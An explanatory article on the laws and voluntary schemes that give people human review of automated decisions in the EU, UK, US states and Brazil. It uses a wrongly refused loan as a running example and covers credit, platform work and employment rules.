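# Human review of automated decisions: legal duties, voluntary schemes and the design of review procedures

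## What it means to have a person review an automated decision

In a human review of an automated decision, a person re-examines a decision that software has made about someone. The affected person requests the review, and the reviewer has the power to change the result. Banks, employers, public offices and online platforms use software to decide who gets a loan, whose job application reaches an interviewer or which accounts to close, and some of these decisions are wrong. The law requires organisations to offer a review for some automated decisions. Organisations offer it voluntarily for others, and the rest may have no review at all.

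An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes enough to affect the outcome. Laws differ on how much a human must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, though statutes call it a controller, deployer, business or platform. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, whether or not they are a customer. An adverse decision is one that refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something for that person.

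Much of the vocabulary comes from data protection law. The EU's law is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, interprets "decision" broadly in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. It counts any conclusion that follows some evaluation of personal information. A shop whose till rejects a type of card that the owner chose not to accept is only applying the owner's rule, whereas a lettings platform that blocks a lease after weighing someone's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour has made a decision. Systems without any artificial intelligence can also fall under the rules, according to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026). Both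 pages belong to a consultation draft of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### A refused loan

Suppose an online lender scores loan applications with a model that draws on records from a credit reference agency. The lender refuses one applicant within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. The score fell below the lender's threshold because the agency's record still shows as unpaid a debt that the applicant paid off two years ago.

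The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects someone. It also names out-of-date data as an error that can spread quickly to large numbers of people. If out-of-date records led to one refusal, the same records may have led to others that week.

The applicant wants a new decision on the loan. The lender could instead apologise, explain which record lowered the score, or correct the file. The applicant may welcome all of these, but even if the lender did them in good faith and considered the matter closed, the refusal would still stand.

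The lender could also correct the record and run the model again. The new decision might well be the one the applicant hoped for, and many applicants would be content with it. But this would not be human review, because no person would have reconsidered the decision. The difference matters when the second decision is also a refusal, or when the model cannot take the applicant's circumstances into account.

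### Before the decision or after it

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), by the ICO, the British regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement is the part a person plays while the decision is being made. Human intervention comes afterwards, when the affected person asks for someone to look at the decision and possibly change it. Human review, in the sense of a re-examination on request, is what the ICO calls human intervention.

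The UK provisions apply only to significant decisions that are "solely" automated, meaning decisions with no meaningful human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags a worker's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement, so it falls outside the provisions. In another example, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody examines the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. That decision is solely automated despite the possibility of a later challenge, because a person has to be involved before the operator applies the decision.

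If an underwriter at the lender had considered the whole file, including the debt record, before refusing the loan, the refusal would have been just as mistaken, but the applicant would have had no right to human intervention under these provisions. An operator can therefore avoid the duty to review decisions afterwards by involving a person before they are made. This is why the regulator insists that the person be actively involved and have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count.

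Operators often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

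Spot checks count as neither human involvement nor human intervention. Suppose a manager at the lender reads a sample of refusals each Friday. This is not human involvement, because the refusals outside the sample reach applicants without anyone having looked at them. It is not human intervention either, because the ICO describes intervention as something the affected person initiates after learning about the decision, and applicants do not initiate spot checks. The lender would be wise to keep the Friday check, which might well uncover the stale debt records, but whether the sample included this particular applicant's refusal would be a matter of luck.

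Other authorities use the words differently, but the labels matter less than when the person takes part and at whose request. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator (AEPD), uses "human intervention" for a person's part before the decision, which the British regulator calls "involvement". Academic writers often prefer to speak of a human "in the loop" or "out of the loop". *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) illustrates these terms with two examples from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. In the first, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, so the human is in the loop. In the second, an AI system may reject a credit card application, provided that a human can review the decision afterwards, so the human is out of the loop.

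### Explanations, corrections, opt-outs and appeals

Several other remedies sit close to review, and operators sometimes offer one of them in its place.

An explanation tells the affected person how the operator reached the decision. For an automated loan decision, the ICO suggests that a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered and what risk factors the system identified. Someone who knows this can judge whether a challenge is worth making. Our applicant, on learning that an old debt lowered the score, would know what to dispute. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX), lists human intervention and an explanation separately. The binding text of Article 22 mentions human intervention but not explanation. For years, people disputed whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation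 at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled in the case of an Austrian citizen on how to weigh the right to clear information about an automated decision against a company's trade secrets, as Rödl & Partner's *France* recounts. That dispute concerns what operators must disclose, and an operator could disclose everything without changing the decision.

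Correcting the data helps with the next application and with other lenders who consult the same record, but it does not by itself reopen the refusal. A review also depends on the correction, because a reviewer who looked only at the old record would probably refuse again. This is why the ICO wants reviewers to consider any new evidence the affected person supplies.

An opt-out has to be made before the decision. Under section 12 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 1998*, which is no longer in force, anyone could send an organisation written notice not to take significant decisions about them solely by automatic means. Under the same section, people who had sent no notice could ask the organisation afterwards to reconsider the decision or make it again on another basis. Cayman Islands law still provides both options. According to the Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Individual rights*, a person can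 object beforehand at any time, or ask for reconsideration within 21 days of hearing that a decision was automated. Our applicant is too late to opt out, and few people would think to do so before being refused.

An appeal to a court takes the dispute outside the organisation, but Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer belongs to the operator or acts for it. A lender reviewing a refused loan is therefore checking its own work, which may be a weakness. However, that review may be the applicant's only chance to have the merits considered again, whereas a person refused a benefit can often go to a tribunal. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, pointed out that some countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against government decisions but no equivalent against private organisations, and expected the European rule to matter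 more in the private sector for that reason.

There are also limits to what the applicant can expect from a review. Bygrave reads the older European rule as requiring an organisation that received a valid objection to re-examine critically the factors behind its decision, but not to change those factors or add to them. Current British guidance is firmer about the reviewer's authority but doesn't specify the result either. The lender's reviewer could carry out a genuine review, accept that the debt is gone, and still refuse the application because, say, the applicant's income is too low.

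### Where a review channel comes from

An operator may have a review channel for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

The broadest rules on human review are general laws that cover automated decisions in most industries. The main European examples are the GDPR and its UK counterpart, each with its own tests for which decisions qualify.

Policing shows how far a rule for one sector can depart from the general rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which rewrote the UK rules on automated decisions, has separate provisions for law enforcement. A police force can withhold the usual safeguards where they would, for example, prejudice the detection of a crime, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore get a review without asking for one, or even knowing there was a decision to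 review. The intelligence services have a different test, which depends on whether a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

A contract with a supplier is the third source. Many operators buy their systems, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) addresses organisations that deploy a vendor's tool as well as those that build their own. A supplier of scoring models could license them on the condition that lenders offer a review of refusals, and the lender could require the supplier to hand over the data reviewers would need. Such terms bind the two companies, but the applicant is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce them. Nor do they relieve the operator of its legal duties. In its report on advertising, the ICO holds that the organisation processing personal information remains responsible, and that organisations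 need evidence from their suppliers and should not rely on contractual assurances alone.

Finally, an operator can offer review of a decision even though no law requires it for that decision. This is voluntary review, while review that a general law or a sector rule requires is mandated review. The boundary is not always sharp. An automatic freeze on a bank account may be serious for one customer and a nuisance for another, and only the first has a clear legal claim to the safeguards. The ICO advises operators to apply the safeguards to every such decision unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. A bank that follows this advice will review some decisions that the law, strictly read, does not require it to review.

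### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The European rule on automated decisions began as a ban, and the right to a human reviewer came later. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to a French political scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. A 1976 draft law would have stopped courts and public authorities from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing. The law passed in 1978 extended the ban to private decisions. French legislators conceded that human decisions were fallible too, but they worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", at a time when such systems hardly existed.

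The European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole Community in 1990. It feared that institutions would come to judge people by their "data shadow" and that individuals would lose any influence over the outcome. The European Parliament and the Council then added exceptions, which made safeguards necessary. Under Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, an organisation could take a solely automated decision in connection with a contract if it granted what the person had asked for, or if suitable measures protected the person's interests. The directive gave "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view" as an example. Our applicant, refused in 1999, might have been entitled to write to the lender. The directive did not mention a human reviewer, but a country could require more than the directive did, and the UK added a right to reconsideration in its 1998 Act.

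Human intervention first appeared in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, but only as an example of a suitable safeguard. In 2014 the European Parliament asked for a right to "human assessment" and to an explanation of the decision that followed. Its version would also have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. Article 22 of the final 2016 text, a compromise, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Where such a decision rests on a contract or on explicit consent, the operator must provide "at least" human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

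Whether Article 22 does more for people than the older Article 15 depends on enforcement. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent. In the UK, the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. They permit most solely automated decisions and give people a right to human intervention in all significant ones. In the EU, the 2016 text still applies. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that, by early 2026, a draft compromise among the member states no longer included a proposal to weaken it.

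## When general laws require human review

A general law gives someone a right to human review only if software contributed enough to the decision, the decision is serious enough, and no exception applies. Some laws also require that the decision went against the person. The refused loan applicant would have no right to review if the claim failed any one of these tests, even with an excellent complaint about the stale debt record.

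Five laws show how differently legislators have set these tests.

| Law | How automated | How serious | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention, where the decision rests on a contract or explicit consent |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention |
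| California: privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | No human involvement, on a three-part definition | Provision or denial of a service in a listed field | An opt-out, or a human appeal in its place |
| Colorado: SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Output "materially influences" the decision | Adverse outcome in a listed field | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated | Affects the person's interests | A review, which need not involve a person |

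### How much automation is enough?

The EU and UK rules both apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that word would let an operator avoid the rules by having an employee press a button, so the UK articles require the human involvement to be meaningful. Anyone applying them must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

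The EU's Court of Justice extended the test in a different way in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. If so, the applicant would have struggled to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated, had not made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

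After SCHUFA, a bank employee's sign-off at the end no longer keeps the whole process outside Article 22. But the judgment makes review awkward because the duties fall on the credit agency, whose staff can change a score but cannot grant a loan. The court also did not define how much a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly", so Article 22 may or may not apply when a lender weighs the score alongside income and employment history. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

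California's regulations set three conditions for human involvement in a decision, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must analyse it alongside other relevant information, and must have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any condition is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement and the rules apply. An underwriter who has full authority over loans but looks only at the score would not meet the conditions.

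The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* starts from the software instead. It covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. This category is very broad, but the output must also "materially influence" the decision. That means it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, recommending a result or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. If the lender's underwriter reads the entire file, considers it carefully and gives the model's score real weight before refusing, the decision is a human one under the law in Britain and France, but an applicant in Colorado may still have a right to review.

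### What a nominal human is worth to an operator

A "solely automated" test gives operators a reason to add a person to the process even if that person contributes nothing. Suppose an employer's system rejects 1,000 job applicants. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds confirming each rejection will finish in under six hours. If 50 of the applicants instead request a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 25 hours of work and a way to receive requests. If those 20 seconds counted as human involvement, the quicker option would also remove the right to review for all 1,000 applicants.

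A recruiter's cursory approval of automated rejections should not count as meaningful involvement under the UK regulator's account of the term. But rejected applicants cannot see how long the recruiter spent on their applications, or whether the recruiter ever disagrees with the system.

The regulator thought that some employers were automating recruitment decisions without realising it. These employers presumably believed that the people already in the process were sufficient. The regulator hedged this view, which rests on conversations with only 30 employers. Applicants are no better off under an honest mistake than under deliberate evasion, because an employer who believes that people are making its decisions has no reason to build a review channel or tell anyone about it. Data protection regulators in the EU plan their own action on recruitment in 2027.

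When a case reaches them, courts can examine whether human involvement in a decision was real. A group of drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist team had made those decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. But it took years of litigation to establish this for a handful of drivers.

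Colorado's test should remove the incentive to add a nominal human reviewer, since a person's involvement does not by itself take a decision outside the act. But the rules under the act may restore some of that incentive. The act allows the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means, including by creating presumptions. In August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for comments on two alternative standards, both of which contained a presumption of material influence that operators could rebut. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), operators would find it easier to escape the act under Standard No. 2, which the interim draft of 6 October adopted.

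Under the October draft, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the affected person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. An operator can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption conflates correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons would trigger it. Crenshaw adds that this weakens the incentive to have people review decisions.

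The point about causation is right, since agreement between a score and a decision does not show that one produced the other. But a presumption mostly determines who has to produce the evidence, and the operator has the file notes, the timestamps and access to the recruiter, while the applicant has only a rejection email. The Chamber would replace the trigger with a test of the decision-maker's authority, understanding and independent review of the information. That test is close to California's definition of human involvement, and it would again let operators avoid the law in the same way.

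SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, raised a narrower issue in September. Financial firms use software to select accounts, applications or transactions for a person to examine, and SIFMA argues that this sorting should not count as materially influencing the person's decision. The act offers some support, because it excludes tools that solely route or organise information for human review. However, if the lender's system approves most applications and passes only the doubtful ones to an underwriter, the underwriter knows before opening each file that the system classed it as doubtful.

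### Which decisions are serious, and which are adverse?

The EU and UK laws do not list covered industries. A decision qualifies if it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online credit application. Neither law separately requires the decision to be adverse, so someone who asked for £10,000 and was offered £4,000 need not prove that the offer amounts to a refusal, but would need to show that the decision was significant.

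California and Colorado both list the fields they cover, including lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also lists insurance, essential government services and public benefits. Within these fields, Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules apply only to the "provision or denial" of a service. They also bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or processing personal information from 100,000 consumers or households a year. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

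Colorado requires human review only when the outcome is adverse. A refusal, a termination or a material reduction qualifies. So does a price or other term materially worse than similar customers receive, if it is reasonably likely to keep the person from the service or fundamentally alter their access to it. The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives several examples. In one, a landlord sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500 when other tenants paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for a flat of the same size. In another, a student receives half the available tuition scholarship. In a third, an employer's system selects 10 of 87 candidates for interview, which produces 77 adverse outcomes.

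The deposit example is generous to the tenant. The test under the act is whether worse terms would limit or effectively deny access, but the draft moves from the higher deposit to the landlord's duties without discussing whether the tenant could still afford the flat. An operator could fairly object to that omission.

The Colorado act doesn't cover some decisions that matter a great deal to people. It excludes advertising, search and content moderation, so it doesn't protect someone who loses a social media account to an automated filter. It also excludes activities relating to technology for fraud prevention, cybersecurity and controls on money laundering. A bank customer may be able to ask for a review if the bank closes their account because a model predicts they will be unprofitable, but probably not if the bank's fraud system led to the closure. The bank's letter might look much the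 same in both cases.

The act also has exemptions for certain kinds of organisation. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to health-care providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Schools and universities covered by the federal student records law can use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing appeals instead of creating new ones.

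### When the law bans the decision instead

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has a right to human intervention. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include human intervention.

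Offering a review afterwards does not make an automated decision lawful if the operator had no exception that allowed it in the first place. The affected person then has grounds to complain that the decision was unlawful. That complaint may be worth more to them than a review, but it usually has to go through a regulator or a court.

The largest example so far is the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber, summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. It began when 171 Uber drivers in France complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, and passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

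The Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The regulator concluded that the decisions were fully automated and breached the GDPR's prohibition on such decisions, and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, but no court has yet given a final judgment.

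The fine is very large, and other operators will have noticed it, but it is less effective as a remedy for drivers. It came four years after the last of the incidents, whereas a driver with a low rating in 2019 needed someone to review the account that week. It also does not compensate drivers for the weeks they spent locked out.

The same conduct might fall outside Colorado's act. The act's employment category covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and platforms commonly treat their drivers as independent contractors. The fraud-prevention exclusion could also apply to suspensions for suspected fraud.

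The UK has moved away from a ban on solely automated decisions. Under its new articles, operators can make most such decisions without relying on any of the three EU exceptions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. The right to human intervention applies even when a statute authorises the decision. Because review is now the main protection, a British applicant loses more than a French one if the review is not meaningful.

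In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier to justify while keeping the right to human intervention. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have made the decision. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi reported that the member states' draft compromise left this proposal out.

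### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A Colorado applicant who meets every condition has a right to review by a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the operator must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define this phrase, and neither Article 22 nor the UK articles contain a comparable limit. The phrase could be read as allowing a landlord with six flats to offer a simpler review than a national bank or, more harshly, as allowing an operator to refuse whenever a review would cost more than the customer's business is worth.

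The August draft rules come closer to the generous reading. They list seven factors to weigh together, none of them decisive:

- the type of review that the case requires;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome can be reversed;
- how much a look at the available primary evidence would add;
- the operator's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
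- whether qualified reviewers are available.

An open list of factors can justify almost any answer, so the burden of proof may matter more. The draft places it on the operator, which would have to show with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable. In the lender's case, the refusal is a moderate harm that a later approval could largely reverse. But the applicant has proof that the debt is gone, and an employee could read it in a few minutes. It is hard to see what specific evidence the lender could offer that this review is not commercially reasonable. The employer with 77 rejected candidates has a better argument, because each review would take longer, the value of the evidence is less clear, and all 77 may ask at once.

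The draft also presumes that review is reasonable where the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The operator can overcome this presumption only with evidence that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

In one worked example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease. Its software counted rental violations against the tenant but did not register that an investigation had cleared the tenant of fault. Checking the software would be pointless because it never had this information, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. The presumption applies because the decision takes away someone's housing. In a variation, all the data are correct and the tenant has a perfect record, but the system still predicts missed rent. The reviewer then needs to examine the system itself, and the company faces a "particularly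 high burden" if it argues that an audit would be unreasonable.

The presumption seems to have two weaknesses. The rule requires severe and irreversible harm, but the example treats the loss of a lease as sufficient without addressing whether it could be reversed. The exception for reviews that "could not change" the outcome is more troubling, because often nobody knows whether a review could change a decision until it is done. An operator confident in its software will be tempted to assume that it couldn't, and the people it has wrongly refused would suffer as a result.

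In another example in the draft, a commercially reasonable review involves very little. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, the system refuses, and the shopper asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score fell below the threshold. No further review is necessary, even of the underlying evidence. A review like this wouldn't help our loan applicant, since the lender's model also worked properly. The applicant's request would need to point to information that the system lacked, which the reviewer should generally consider under the draft. If the applicant merely objected, the reviewer might check only that the system had worked properly. People who don't know what the system relied on will find it hard to identify what it lacked.

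Business groups think the rules require too much and take effect too soon. Crenshaw argues that the October draft is still more prescriptive about human review than the act itself, and asks for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while operators adapt. Crenshaw replies, reasonably, that such a statement is not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups, which also fear conflicts with existing laws.

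Consumer groups have the opposite worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The groups called the draft a positive step, but Williams warned that many of its provisions would let operators "continue to avoid responsibility". That criticism plausibly applies to the limit on review, because the operator first judges what is reasonable, and a person refused a review may have no practical way to test that judgment.

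That person also cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if the attorney general considers a violation curable, the operator generally has 60 days to fix it before facing an action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A lender could therefore refuse a request for review, receive a notice months later, and then provide the review without penalty.

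The final rules had not appeared by early December. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act requires the office to adopt rules before 1 January 2027, and the office had planned to circulate its revised draft by 23 September. That draft came out about two weeks late. In August, the Colorado Department of Law warned in its official statement of purpose, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, that comments might lead to significant changes, so the seven factors and the presumption could still change. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January, whether or not the rules are final.

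### Oversight without a request, and review without a person

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not create a right to review. These systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Operators must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system.

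These duties apply whether or not anyone complains, and the overseer does not owe them to any particular applicant. An overseer at the lender might monitor the refusal rate all year without opening the file of the person with the outdated debt record. Article 86 entitles individuals only to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so an applicant who wants a reviewer has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

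Brazil gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed but does not guarantee that a human will do the review. Its 2018 data protection law originally let people request a review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affected their interests, including decisions about their credit. The government removed those words by executive order before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the human reviewer, with a provision that let the data protection authority adjust the requirement to an organisation's size and the volume of data it handles. President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would burden companies, especially start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit, and the veto stood.

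Article 20 still grants a right to review, but a Brazilian lender can apparently answer a request by rerunning the application through software. If neither the data nor the model has changed, the applicant will probably be refused again.

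## Rules for particular sectors: credit, work, health insurance and government

Legislators writing rules for a single industry can name the decisions that matter, such as refusing a loan or closing an account, and can choose a reviewer who knows the subject. Several sector rules also apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so there is no need to establish how automated it was. But the protection is uneven, because some of these rules require a person to be involved before the decision is made but offer no recourse afterwards, and many decisions fall in sectors that have no such rule.

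### Credit

In the EU, our loan applicant now has a better claim under the Consumer Credit Directive than under Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has applied through national implementing laws since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000.

Before lenders conclude a credit agreement, Article 18 of the directive requires them to assess whether the borrower can repay. If that assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the applicant can ask for human intervention. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, hear the applicant's view, and on request review the assessment and the decision on the loan.

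Article 18 covers far more decisions than Article 22 because it applies when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, not only when the decision is based "solely" on it. If an underwriter reads the whole file and weighs the score, the decision falls outside Article 22, but the applicant can still ask for a review under Article 18. The European Parliament's summary likewise says the right exists "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing. Article 18 also places the duty on the lender, which avoids the awkward result of the SCHUFA judgment.

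A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so the reviewer has to redo the assessment and follow the result rather than approve anyone who makes a good case. This should help our applicant, because the directive requires accurate information, verified where necessary, and the record of the old debt is wrong.

Another provision may make reviewers cautious about approving loans. Once the parties have signed, the lender cannot cancel the loan or worsen its terms on the grounds that its assessment was wrong, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information. This makes a mistaken approval hard to undo, whereas the lender loses one customer if it wrongly refuses a loan.

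Article 18 requires the lender to inform the applicant of a rejection "without delay" and to mention the automated processing, the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. It sets no deadline for the review itself, which can take as long as national law or the lender's own practice allows. It also does not specify the reviewer's training or seniority.

US federal credit law focuses on what lenders must tell applicants. The same rules apply whether a person or software made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must identify the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get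 a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

These rules would partly help our applicant. The reasons for the refusal would include an unpaid debt, the credit report would show which one, and the agency would have to correct the entry. But the lender would not have to reopen the refusal, because federal credit law gives no general right to a human decision.

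### Work

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and they can lose their income overnight when a company switches off their account. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires human involvement both in making that decision and after it. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Fully automatic suspensions, such as those behind the Dutch fine against Uber, would break this rule whatever the company offered afterwards.

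Article 11 then lets workers, or in some cases their representatives, request a review of any decision that an automated system took or supported, including a refusal to pay for completed work. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. The platform has two weeks from receiving a review request to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

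These terms are good and much more definite than those in the Consumer Credit Directive, but they still leave some room for a poor review. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on review requires a reply from "the digital labour platform" without specifying who must reconsider the case. The contact person needs enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, while the power to override automated decisions is an Article 10 requirement for staff who oversee the systems. A sensible platform would give both jobs to the same people, but a less careful one could answer every request with a letter from someone who cannot restore an account.

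The deadline for correcting a decision can also fall before the deadline for replying to the worker. The two weeks for a reply run from the worker's request, while the two weeks for rectification run from "the adoption of the decision". If a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 11 March, the platform must correct the mistake by 15 March but has until 25 March to reply. National legislators could fix this, and a platform would be safer working to the earlier date.

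The question is still theoretical for most app workers in the EU, because all but four member states missed the 2 December deadline for putting the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported this the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a report for a Hungarian news site, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only the first three, with about half of the other 24 states still debating legislation and France still drafting its own. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

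A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Until France passes a law implementing the directive, a driver in Lyon cannot hold a platform to the two-week deadline and has to rely on the GDPR. In Germany, there is the further difficulty that many food couriers work for subcontractors. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea. Direct employment would make it easier to request a review, because a courier who delivers for one company and has a contract with another may not know which of them to ask.

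Seattle's ordinance on deactivation, in force since 1 January 2025, covers companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide. In most cases a company must investigate fairly and give a worker 14 days' notice before closing the account, though it can act at once over egregious misconduct. The worker can challenge the decision internally, and the company has 14 days to respond. The response must include the evidence for the deactivation, a reversal, or the reasons for needing more time. Someone with authority to reinstate the worker must certify the response, which closes the gap in the EU's text. The ordinance does not protect ride-hailing drivers, who come under Washington state law.

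Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee then receives a written notice that names someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data involved.

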